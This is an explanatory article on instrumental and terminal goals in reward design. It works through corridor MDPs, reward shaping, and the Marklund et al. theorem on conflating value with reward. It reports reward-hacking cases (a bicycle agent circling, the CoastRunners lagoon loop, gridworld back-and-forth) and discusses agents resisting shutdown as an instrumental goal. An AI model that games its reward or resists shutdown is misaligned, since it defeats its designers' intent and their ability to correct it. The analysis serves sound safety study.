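# Instrumental and terminal goals in reward design: the toy examples behind instrumental convergence

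## Reward, value, and the difference between means and ends

An agent's terminal goals are things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are things it wants because they lead to something else. For example, a carpenter wants a hammer to drive nails, but people need no further reason to want happiness. Moral philosophers make much the same distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value, although some, including John Dewey, have denied that anyone can sensibly judge ends apart from the means to them.

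Designers of artificial learning systems often state what they want as a number that the system tries to maximize. They then have to decide whether the number should rise only when the system achieves the end they care about, or also when it takes the steps that are usually a means to it. The distinction between means and ends also underlies instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means serve so many ends that very different agents are likely to pursue them.

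Researchers study both matters with toy examples, which are small chains and grids that a reader can work through by hand. Most of these come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

### A corridor with a key in it

An agent starts at one end of a row of five tiles: start, A, K, B and Goal. A key lies on K, and a locked door stands between B and Goal. The agent picks up the key by moving onto K. At each step it can move left, move right or stay. It receives a reward of 10 for entering Goal, which ends the run, and no reward anywhere else.

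The corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment as states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The tiles are the states, and every move succeeds with certainty. A state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Position is enough here because the agent cannot reach B without crossing K. If the agent could go around K, each state would also have to include whether it holds the key.

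A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The reward is the number the agent receives for making a move or being in a state. K is an intermediate state, one on the way to the goal.

Most models also include a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next move, 9 if it comes one move later, and 8.1 if it comes two moves later. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. The optimal value is the value under the best available policy.

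These values are easiest to compute backwards from Goal, which has a value of zero because the run ends there and no reward follows. The move from B into Goal earns 10, so B has a value of 10. The move from K to B earns no reward, so K has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same calculation gives A a value of 8.1 and start a value of 7.29. In general, the optimal value of a state is the reward for the best next move plus 0.9 times the value of the state it leads to. This is the Bellman equation.

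| Tile | Reward on entering | Optimal value | Value if the agent moves left or right at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 7.29 | 2.75 |
| A | 0 | 8.10 | 3.36 |
| K | 0 | 9.00 | 4.72 |
| B | 0 | 10.00 | 7.12 |
| Goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much value depends on the policy. A random walker bumps into the left-hand wall and wanders back and forth, so the key tile is worth about half as much to it as to an agent that walks straight on.

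K gives no reward itself but has a value of 9, and this gap between reward and value is what "instrumental" means in an MDP. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) make the same translation in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where the reward function expresses a person's terminal goals and the instrumental goals are the states from which that person anticipates later reward. By this test A and B are instrumental too, and B more so than K, because value rises with nearness to the reward as well as with usefulness. K still deserves the attention because picking up a key looks like an achievement, so a designer is more likely to want to reward it than a step along an empty floor.

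Chess has the same structure on a larger scale. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) leaves draws aside and assigns a reward of 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one, and 0 to all others. The player cares about protecting the queen only to the extent that the queen helps to win. A position with an extra queen therefore has high value but a reward of 0, like K.

The discount factor determines how far value extends back from the goal. An agent has instrumental goals only to the extent that later rewards affect its choices. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values from B back to start are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. With a discount factor of 0, only B has any value, so an agent standing on A has no reason to prefer the key to the wall.

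### Why the agent does not stay on the key

Suppose the agent has just reached K. Moving right is worth 9. Staying for one step and then moving right is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and stepping back to A and returning to K before moving right is worth 7.29. Waiting ten steps first reduces the value to about 3.1, and an agent that never leaves K gets nothing. K's value comes entirely from the reward at Goal, which the agent can collect only by leaving K.

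A useful state becomes a trap only when something beyond its usefulness, such as a bonus on the key tile, keeps the agent there.

This argument depends partly on discounting. With a discount factor of 1, an agent that idles on K for a thousand steps and then walks to Goal collects the same 10 as one that goes straight there. Idling still gains nothing, but it no longer lowers the return. Designers who don't discount often apply a penalty for each step instead. With a penalty of 1 per step, the values from B back to start are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and delay lowers the return again.

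A change to the map shows that a correctly rewarded agent stops pursuing a means it no longer needs. If the designer unlocks the door and opens a passage straight from A to B, A is now two moves from Goal. Its value rises from 8.1 to 9, and the best policy no longer visits K, even though the reward function has not changed. K keeps its value of 9 because an agent starting there would still be two moves from Goal. A state can therefore have a high value even if a good policy never visits it.

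This analysis concerns the best policy for the new map. A program trained on the old map may well keep fetching the key, and that possibility needs separate treatment.

### Tasks that do not end

Many tasks have no natural end. Suppose one more step returns the agent from Goal to start, with no reward, and the agent begins again. A lap now takes five steps and earns a reward of 10, or 2 per step. This is the average reward, the reward per step over an unlimited run. Marklund and colleagues use it to rank policies, and a higher average is better. An agent that rests on K for one step in every lap earns 10 in six steps, or about 1.67 per step. An agent that stays on K forever averages 0.

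Without discounting, the rewards of an endless run add up to infinity, so we subtract the average reward per move from each reward before adding. The result for each state is its relative value, the advantage an agent gains by being there. The average reward here is 2 per move, and K is two moves ahead of start, so K's relative value is 4 above start's. A's is 2 above start's and B's is 6 above. Goal's is 2 below start's, because the agent has already received the reward for entering Goal and still has an unrewarded move ahead. If the designer rewards being on Goal instead of entering it, as Marklund and colleagues do in their model, the 10 counts towards Goal's relative value, which becomes 8 above start's. The other relative values stay the same.

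The endless version also separates end states from terminal goals, since the word "terminal" is often used loosely for both. An end state is one that the agent cannot leave or that ends the run. In an MDP, a terminal goal is whatever the true reward is given for. Goal was both in the original corridor. When the agent walks laps, Goal is still the terminal goal but is no longer an end state. The corridor could also have an end state that is not a terminal goal, such as a pit beside A that ends the run and gives no reward.

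### Rewards are not yet goals

Reinforcement learning relies on a working assumption called the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of numbers received over time. Even if this is true, three things can differ: the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants; the proxy reward, which is used to train the agent; and the aim of the trained agent's behaviour, which may be something that neither reward describes.

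The true reward and the proxy reward are the same in the corridor by construction, but that does not settle what the agent has learned to aim at. A policy of always moving right earns the full 10 on every run, and "get to Goal", "get to the right-hand end" and "fetch the key, then try the next door" describe it equally well in this corridor. Saying that such an agent "wants" Goal is therefore shorthand, and it is safe only for an idealised agent that computes values from the reward and acts on them.

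Whether something is a means or an end also depends on whose reward we count. Marklund and colleagues recall an explanation from evolutionary biology for why animals seem to be born wanting food and play, which affect genetic fitness only indirectly. Play is a means to fitness, but it is an end in terms of the animal's own reward.

### Alice and the vegetables

People have no explicit reward function, and their choices are a poor guide to their reasons. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI assistant learns what Alice likes by watching her choices. Offered ice cream or vegetables, Alice takes the vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike the taste but believe they are better for her health.

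Both readings can fit the same choice. Suppose Alice eats only for taste, and vegetables are worth 3 to her and ice cream 1. She chooses vegetables by a margin of 2. Now suppose she values the taste of vegetables at −1 and the taste of ice cream at 3, but expects vegetables to bring her 6 in later health and ice cream none. The totals are 5 and 3, so she again chooses vegetables by a margin of 2. In the terms of the corridor example, her choice follows value, which is the sum of what she enjoys now and what she expects to gain later. An observer who sees only her choice cannot tell how much each part contributes.

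The difference matters when the options change, for example when Alice is offered an ice cream as healthy as the vegetables. If she eats for taste, she still chooses the vegetables, 3 against 1. If she eats for health, she switches to the ice cream, which now comes to 9 against 5 for the vegetables. To help her, an assistant should cook vegetables more often if she eats for taste and look for healthier ice cream if she eats for health.

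Alice's reason for eating vegetables also depends on her belief that they are good for her health. If that belief turns out to be wrong, her reason disappears, but she still wants to be healthy. An assistant that had recorded vegetables as something she enjoys would keep serving them.

### Four ways to end up at the means

An agent may stay at a state like K, return to it or seek it out for four different reasons, which discussions of instrumental goals often conflate. A designer can reward the means directly, for example with a bonus for picking up the key. A reward learned from people's choices can include the means, as it would if the assistant mistook Alice's vegetables for a treat. An agent trained on a correct reward can still learn to pursue the means, perhaps because the key and the goal always appeared together in training. Finally, a state can be useful for so many goals that most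 optimal agents head for it, even though no reward function assigns it a reward and no agent seeks it for its own sake.

Resistance to shutdown shows why it is useful to distinguish these mechanisms, because more than one of them could produce it. The familiar argument is that an agent can achieve very little once it is switched off, so staying on is a means to almost any end. Marklund and colleagues describe a different route, using a hypothetical case in which a person's terminal goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have high value, and a proxy reward that mixes value into reward gives the agent a little reward for each step. The agent can collect these rewards only while it is running, so it may have reason to keep taking such steps and never finish. Removing the rewards for intermediate steps would fix the problem for that agent. It would not help with a robot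 that is correctly rewarded for fetching coffee, because the robot still has to be on to fetch it.

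## Paying an agent for intermediate steps

Designers reward intermediate steps because an untrained agent may never find the reward at the end. It starts by moving more or less at random, and until it reaches Goal it has no evidence that one policy is better than another. In the five-tile corridor this hardly matters, because an agent that moves left or right at random reaches Goal after 20 moves on average. That average grows roughly with the square of the distance, so if Goal is 100 moves away, it is 10,100 moves.

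The search takes far longer when a single mistake undoes the agent's progress. Suppose each tile offers one right move and one wrong one, and any wrong move sends the agent back to the start. An agent choosing at random needs 30 moves on average to make four right moves in a row, and about 2.1 million to make twenty. Suppose the designer then adds a bonus after the tenth right move, and the agent can repeat any sequence that has once earned a reward. It finds the bonus after about 2,000 moves. It needs about 12,000 more to find the remaining ten right moves, because it has to repeat the first ten before each attempt, but the whole search is still almost 150 times shorter than without the bonus.

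Even when an agent receives a reward or penalty, it has to work out which of its moves caused it. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and then receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. Any of the three turns could have caused the fall. Randløv's simulated rider learned to balance from that penalty alone, after about 500 falls. Beginners fall all the time, so the penalty comes early and often. By contrast, a beginner whose longest ride in the first 151 attempts was seven metres will not reach a distant destination by chance.

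Reward shaping means adding rewards for partial progress. It speeds up learning, but DeepMind (2020) warns that it can also change which policy is best. The corridor example shows how large a bonus must be to change the best policy.

### A bonus for reaching the key

Suppose the designer adds a bonus b every time the agent enters K and leaves the reward of 10 at Goal as it was. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent on K can walk to Goal, which is still worth 9. It can also step back to A and enter K again, and keep doing so forever. The bonus then arrives on every second move, and the total is

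0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74b

This exceeds 9 when b is greater than 1.9. For any discount factor, looping wins when b exceeds 10 × (1 − discount²).

With a bonus of 2, looping is worth 9.47, more than the 9 for going straight to Goal, so the agent never reaches Goal. With a bonus of 1.8, looping is worth 8.53, so the agent goes straight there. No bonus makes the agent prefer to take a few detours and then go to Goal. If the bonus is b, a single detour before going to Goal is worth 0.9b + 7.29, which exceeds 9 only if b exceeds 1.9. After the detour the agent is back on K with the same choice, so if one detour is worth taking, the agent keeps looping.

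An agent on B, one move from Goal, would also turn back. Entering Goal is worth 10, but returning to K and looping there is worth 2 / 0.19, or about 10.5.

A more patient agent is easier to trap. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to 0.199, about a fiftieth of the reward at Goal. A high discount factor normally helps an agent pursue distant goals, but here it favors looping, because the agent collects the reward at Goal only once and can collect the bonus indefinitely. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of walking to Goal from 9 to 9.9 and the value of looping from 4.74b to about 49.7b.

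The exact wording of the reward rule also matters. If the designer gives b for every step the agent spends on K, instead of for every entry, the agent can earn the bonus by standing still. At a discount factor of 0.9, standing still forever is worth 10b, so a bonus above 0.9 is enough to keep the agent on K.

The threshold is different if designers use a penalty for each step instead of a discount. If every move subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, the two-move loop produces a net gain only when b is more than 2. This threshold doesn't depend on the reward at Goal. When b is above 2, raising that reward from 10 to 1,000 would not stop the agent from looping, because an endless loop with any net gain eventually earns more.

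A time limit makes the agent reach Goal late instead of never. Suppose the run stops after 100 moves, with no discount and no step penalty, and the agent can see how many moves remain. For any positive bonus below 10, its best plan is to enter K 49 times and walk into Goal on the last move.

### When the goal can be collected again

Small bonuses do so much damage in this corridor because reaching Goal ends the agent's income. Suppose instead that Goal leads back to start, as in the endless version, so that a lap takes five moves. A lap now earns 10 + b, or (10 + b)/5 per move. Looping at K earns b/2 per move. Looping wins only if

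b/2 > (10 + b)/5, which means b > 6.67

With a bonus of 2, the agent earns 2.4 per move by doing laps and 1 by looping, so the bonus that previously kept it away from Goal forever no longer does.

The change from discounted to average reward does not explain this difference. If we keep the discount and let the agent walk laps, looping earns more when b exceeds 10 × (1 − discount²) / (1 − discount³), and that threshold barely changes with the discount factor.

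| How the agent counts future reward | Looping wins above this bonus if Goal ends the run | Looping wins above this bonus if Goal leads back to start |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.01 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.199 | 6.70 |
| Average reward | 0 | 6.67 |

The protection depends on how soon the agent can collect the goal again. If a lap takes n moves, the average-reward threshold is 20/(n − 2), which falls to 1 for a lap of 22 moves and to 0.1 for a lap of 202. A goal that the agent can collect again only after a long wait is therefore almost as vulnerable as one that ends the run. Marklund and colleagues centre their analysis on this condition.

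### Paying only once

The designer could give the bonus only the first time the agent enters K. After that, stepping back earns nothing and walking to Goal is still worth 9, so even a bonus of 1,000 does not make the agent loop.

The agent's position then no longer fully describes its state. Entering K gives a reward of b on the first visit and nothing on the second, so the model has to record whether the agent has already collected the bonus. The corridor has seven states: start and A before the bonus, and all five tiles after it. The value of A is b + 8.1 before the bonus and 8.1 afterwards.

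In a straight corridor, an agent that cannot remember whether it has collected the bonus loses little, because moving right is best either way. It does worse if the bonus is at the end of a side branch. Unless it chooses at random, an agent without memory makes the same choice every time it reaches the junction, so it either ignores the bonus or keeps returning to the tile after the bonus is gone.

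*Goal cycle environments* describes a gridworld, a small world of square tiles, with a more elaborate reward rule of this type. An agent earns a reward the first time it steps on each goal tile in a run, and again whenever it moves from one goal to the next in the right order. It gets a penalty for stepping on a goal out of order. The goals look identical to the agent, so it has to keep track of where it has been.

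A once-only bonus can still distort behaviour, but only to a limited extent. On the changed map, where the door is unlocked and a passage leads straight from A to B, going directly to Goal from A is worth 9, and going through K is worth b + 8.1. If the once-only bonus is above 0.9, the agent wastes one move fetching a key it doesn't need, then goes on to Goal.

Bonuses that can each be earned only once can still add up. Suppose a chess program earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.2 for each piece it captures. It can't capture the same piece twice, but it earns more by losing after fourteen captures (1.8) than by winning after three (1.6).

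### The bicycle and the soccer player

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent received rewards for getting closer to the goal but none for arriving. It learned to ride in circles at varying distances from the goal, collecting rewards without ever completing the task.

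The agent can earn reward by riding in circles under this rule, because it is rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away. Suppose it earns 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal, and each circle takes it from 100 metres away to 60 and back. Each circle then earns 40. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 and then the reward stops, so three circles already earn more. A circle centred on the goal would earn nothing, because the distance would never change.

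The circling occurred in real training runs, though Randløv and Alstrøm had not set out to study it. They report solving the combined task, so the fault lay in one version of the reward and not in the learning method.

One way to stop the agent from gaining reward by circling is to penalize it for moving away from the goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of simulated navigation tasks, does this by rewarding the agent in proportion to its previous distance from the goal minus its current one. The penalty for the 40 metres lost on a circle then cancels the reward for the 40 metres gained. However, *Keeping Your Distance*, a paper on tasks with rare rewards, warns that simple distance-to-goal shaping often fails because the agent gets stuck at a local optimum, a policy that beats every similar policy but is not the best overall. For example, if a wall stands between the agent and the goal,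 the agent may learn to press against the wall because every route around it begins with a penalized move away from the goal.

People often tell the bicycle story together with one about soccer. A designer rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball, reasoning that possession matters. In the usual telling, the agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. This is an anecdote, and people retell it without giving the size of the reward or any scores.

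Even so, the arithmetic behind the soccer story is plausible. A soccer match restarts after a goal, so the agent can score again, as in the corridor with laps. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 100 and takes 300 moves, including ten touches of the ball, and each touch gives a reward of b. An agent that plays properly averages (100 + 10b)/300 per move, and one that stands by the ball and touches it on every second move averages b/2. The second agent gets more reward if b is above about 0.71, less than a hundredth of the reward for a goal.

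### Two boat races

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that the score reflected the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

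The agent could keep scoring by circling the lagoon because the targets reappeared. If each target had counted only once per race, a second circle would have earned no points, and the agent would have had to travel on to score more.

DeepMind describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fits the effect but can mislead about the cause. OpenAI's researchers used a score that somebody else had designed for human players, most of whom understood that the point was to finish the race. They didn't add a bonus to a reward that was otherwise correct. The score therefore rewarded the means in place of the end, whereas the corridor rewards both.

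OpenAI's account is better evidence than the soccer story because the company trained the agent itself and published a measured result. But it is a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, since the post describes one agent and does not compare it with an agent trained on a corrected reward.

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the boat race into an experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their version is a ring of eight tiles, and every second tile has an arrow pointing clockwise. The designers want the agent to complete as many laps as possible in 100 moves. The code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for every move and adds 3 whenever the agent enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It also keeps a second score, hidden from the agent, which rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for each counterclockwise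 move.

A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 per move. The agent can also step onto an arrow, step back off it and repeat. That earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two moves, which is also 0.5 per move.

| Over 100 moves | Reward per move | Total reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing clockwise | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Going back and forth over one arrow | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

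Both policies produce the same sequence of rewards, +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so they tie under any discount factor. Changing the reward for an arrow doesn't help, because both policies cross an arrow on every second move. A reward of any size for a completed lap would break the tie, but the environment would then have to track the agent's progress around the whole ring. Otherwise, the agent could collect the lap reward by stepping back and forth across the finish line.

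Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this task. They trained each for a million moves with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward, and both went back and forth instead of completing the race. The reward did not favor either policy, so something about the learning process must have led to this result, probably because an agent exploring at random finds a two-move loop much sooner than an eight-move lap.

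This is the strongest evidence among the four cases, because the researchers published the environment and measured the intended behaviour separately from the reward. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the CoastRunners result, because looping in the gridworld earned exactly as much reward as racing, whereas in CoastRunners it earned more.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, since the agent did nothing that its reward discouraged, and they agree that the algorithms are not at fault. But they argue that designers of complex tasks will almost always leave loopholes, so we should want agents that follow the intention behind a reward and not only its letter.

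They also point out that this type of loophole does not correct itself. An agent that handles unfamiliar surroundings badly can earn more reward by improving, but an agent with a faulty reward earns nothing extra by noticing the fault. More training should therefore make it better at going back and forth.

### Sutton and Barto's warning

In the same year as the bicycle paper, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published *Reinforcement Learning*, which became the field's standard textbook. Marklund and colleagues quote its advice that designers should not use rewards to teach an agent what they already know about how to do the task. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent rewarded for reaching subgoals may learn to collect those rewards without ever doing what the designers wanted.

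Applied strictly, this rule forbids some harmless rewards. A bonus of 1 for the key does no harm in the corridor at a discount factor of 0.9, and a bonus given only once never causes a loop. But we could work out those thresholds only because we knew the shortest way to collect the bonus twice, which the designer of a larger task may not know. An agent that plays for long enough will try many more routes than its designer can think of. The people who trained the CoastRunners agent, for example, didn't expect it to circle in the lagoon.

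Some designers follow this advice. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, the documentation for a driving simulator, explains why its reward leaves out things like keeping a safe distance from the car in front. That car could brake at any time, so an agent that wants to avoid a crash already has a reason to keep its distance. As in the corridor, a safe distance has value without a reward of its own, and the designers rely on the agent to discover that.

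Others who work on driving seem to have been less careful. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for errors in reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of it. The checks look for several kinds of error, so this result does not show how often designers rewarded a means as if it were an end.

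Leaving out the bonus prevents loops, but it also brings back the problem that led designers to add it, because an agent that needs twenty right moves in a row may never earn a reward. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to reward a language model for each reasoning step or only for the final answer. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) offered a way to keep the guidance without the loops. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lacked a particular mathematical form, now known as potential-based shaping, in which the agent loses the bonus it earned for advancing whenever it retreats.

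## A three-state example in which a small error is enough

The designer of the corridor picked the bonus for the key arbitrarily, but bonuses based on how useful each state is can also lead to bad results. A designer using this method might give K a small fraction of its value of 9. Marklund and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reject the hypothesis that an agent that earns a little reward wherever a person sees value will take roughly the route that the person would take, and so do little harm. In their three-state environment, mixing a small share of value into the reward leads a perfect optimiser to the worst possible result.

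### The model

The agent has two actions, move and stay, and receives a reward for each step it spends in a state. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. To reach the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, it has to pass through an instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1.

| State | Reward | Next state after "move" | Next state after "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
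| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise common state | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

Both actions lead from the terminal goal back to the common state. If the agent could stay at the terminal goal, it would collect M at every step and the difficulty would disappear.

A firm that depends on large contracts is in a similar position. Most weeks it waits for a client to invite bids. Preparing a bid costs money, but winning the contract brings in far more. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal is like a firm that keeps revising its bid and never submits it.

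Marklund and colleagues illustrate the model with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. On each lap, an agent that always moves then spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. The lap earns 20 − 1 = 19 over 17 steps, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step, which is the highest possible. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0, and one that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1. That is the lowest possible average, because no state has a lower reward, and Marklund and colleagues call a policy that earns it severely misaligned.

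As in the endless corridor, a state's relative value is its reward, minus the average reward, plus the relative value of the next state. If we set the common state's relative value to 0, the terminal goal's is 20 − 1.12 + 0 = 18.88, and the instrumental goal's is −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of any state, but its relative value is almost as high as the terminal goal's.

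### Mixing value into reward

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a weighted average of reward and value. A proxy reward conflates the two to degree β if, in every state,

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal value

where β is above 0 and at most 1. When β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward. When β is 1, the proxy is the value itself. The definition also covers any proxy that fits this formula after we multiply all its rewards by the same positive number or add the same number to each of them, because neither change affects which policy has the highest average.

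With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the proxy reward is 0 in the common state, −1 + 17.76β at the instrumental goal, and 20 − 1.12β at the terminal goal. As β increases, the reward at the terminal goal falls only slightly, but the reward at the instrumental goal rises quickly.

An agent that maximises the proxy compares two policies. Doing laps earns the two goals' proxy rewards once every 17 steps. Staying at the instrumental goal earns that state's proxy reward at every step. Staying is better if 17 times the instrumental goal's proxy reward exceeds the sum of both, which means that the instrumental goal's proxy reward must be more than a sixteenth of the terminal goal's. Substituting the formulas gives

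16 × (−1 + 17.76β) > 20 − 1.12β, which means β > 0.126

This is a case of a general condition that Marklund and colleagues prove as Lemma 4. The agent ends up at the instrumental goal if the proxy reward there is higher than in the common state and also satisfies

instrumental goal > (common state + ε × terminal goal) / (1 + ε)

where each name stands for the proxy reward in that state.

| β | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy reward at terminal goal | Average proxy reward from laps | Average proxy reward from staying at instrumental goal | True average reward of the policy the agent chooses |
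|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 19.94 | 1.17 | −0.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The error doesn't lower the agent's true average reward until β exceeds 0.126. Just above that value, the reward drops from the best possible to the worst possible, and the agent would have done better by never leaving the common state.

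Someone who inspected the proxy at β = 0.15 might not notice a problem, because the terminal goal still has the highest reward, about twelve times that of the instrumental goal. But the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only once in 17 steps.

The damage comes from rewarding the agent for the value of its current state. The same values are harmless if the agent is rewarded only for the change in value from one state to the next, because these changes cancel out around any loop. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves this cancellation for rewards based on progress.

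### How small the error can be

The threshold of 0.126 depends on both M and ε. Lemma 4 gives it in general as

β > (1 + 2ε)(1 + ε + εM) / ((1 + ε + ε²)M + 2ε + ε²)

As M grows, the penalty of 1 at the instrumental goal becomes negligible compared with M, and the threshold approaches ε(1 + 2ε)/(1 + ε + ε²), which is about 0.07 for ε = 1/15.

| Chance of leaving the common state (ε) | Threshold for M = 3 | M = 20 | M = 1,000 | Limit as M grows |
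|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.606 | 0.288 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| 1/15 | 0.428 | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 1/100 | 0.348 | 0.061 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M. Neither a large reward at the terminal goal nor a long wait is therefore enough on its own to make the environment fragile. With ε = 1/5, a β of 0.2 is harmless however large M becomes. With M = 3, the threshold stays above a third even if the agent almost never leaves the common state.

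To explain the effect informally, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that equals the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20. They note that the agent will stay there if ε is small and M is large. By Lemma 4, it stays only if ε is below 1/19, whatever the size of M. Their illustration uses ε = 1/15, which is slightly too large. With M = 20, the agent would earn a proxy reward of 1 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and 21/17, or about 1.24, per step by doing laps, so it would keep doing laps. This doesn't affect their theorem, but ε has to be smaller than the example might suggest.

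The agent's behavior is also much more sensitive to errors at the instrumental goal than in the other two states. Suppose M = 20, ε = 1/15, and the designer gets just one of the three rewards wrong. Raising the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to anything above 1.25, an error of just over 2.25, keeps the agent there and ruins the result. In the common state, the reward would have to rise from 0 to above 9.5 before the agent stopped doing laps. At the terminal goal, it would have to fall from 20 to below 1.

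If the instrumental goal's reward is too high, the agent behaves the same way whether the cause was a typing mistake or a designer who confused means with ends. But that confusion is a reason to expect errors in this direction, because it raises the reward of exactly those states that are useful but not rewarding in themselves.

### The theorem

Marklund and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, covers any degree of conflation β\*, however small. If the proxy conflates reward and value to at least that degree for every M and every ε between 0 and 1, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1.

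Their proof shows that both conditions of Lemma 4 hold whenever ε is below β\*/3 and M is above 9/β\*². For a β\* of 0.1, ε must be below 1/30 and M above 900 to meet these bounds. The bounds are sufficient but much stricter than necessary. With ε = 1/30 and β = 0.1, the exact formula shows that an M of 17 is enough.

The theorem implies that no degree of conflation is safe in all environments, because we choose the degree first and then choose M and ε to suit it. For any fixed M and ε, some degree of conflation does no harm, such as 0.1 in the worked example. A designer therefore has to know something about the environment, and can't rule out the problem just by keeping β below, say, 1 per cent.

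### The triangle

Marklund and colleagues also explain the result geometrically. Over a long run, each policy divides the agent's time among the three states. The three shares add up to 1, so we can draw them as a point in an equilateral triangle. The bottom left corner represents spending all the time in the common state, the bottom right at the instrumental goal, and the top at the terminal goal.

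Policies can reach only a small part of this triangle. Even an agent that always moves spends only 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal, so the reachable points form a triangle with the same base and 1/17 of the height. The agent stays in the common state at one bottom corner, stays at the instrumental goal at the other, and always moves at the top corner.

We can draw any reward function as an arrow in this picture. The farther a policy's point lies in the direction of the arrow, the higher its average reward. Unless two policies tie, the best policy is at one of the triangle's three corners. As the arrow turns, the best policy stays at the same corner until another corner gives a higher average reward, so the agent's behaviour changes suddenly.

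With M = 20, the arrow for the true reward leans about 2.4 degrees to the left of vertical, and the peak is the farthest point in that direction. The bottom right corner becomes the farthest point once the arrow turns past the perpendicular to the edge between that corner and the peak. The triangle is so flat that this edge is nearly horizontal, and its perpendicular leans only about 3.2 degrees to the right. Conflation turns the reward arrow towards the value arrow, which leans 54 degrees to the right, and a turn of less than 6 degrees is enough to change the best corner.

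Marklund and colleagues draw the same picture for other values of M and ε. With M = 3 and ε = 1/5, the flat triangle is taller and the reward arrow leans further to the left, so the arrow has to turn about 23 degrees.

### Two properties of the environment

Marklund and colleagues attribute the result to two properties that they also expect to find in more complex environments. The agent cannot visit high-reward states often, and it can often visit states that have high value but give rewards well below average.

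Changing the model shows what each property contributes. If ε is 1, the agent leaves the common state on its first move. It can then visit the terminal goal every third step, and with M = 20 it averages 19/3, or about 6.33, per step. Even if the proxy is pure value, with β = 1, staying at the instrumental goal earns 6.33 per step and cycling through the states earns 6.67, so no degree of conflation keeps this agent from the terminal goal.

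Now suppose ε is 1/15 again, but the agent cannot stay at the instrumental goal. It can then collect the extra proxy reward only once per lap, so the extra reward gives it one more reason to do laps.

The low reward at the instrumental goal determines how much harm the agent does by staying. If the true reward there were 1 instead of −1, laps would average 21/17, or about 1.24, and an agent that never left the instrumental goal would average 1. Its policy would still be wrong, but its average reward would be only about 0.24 lower.

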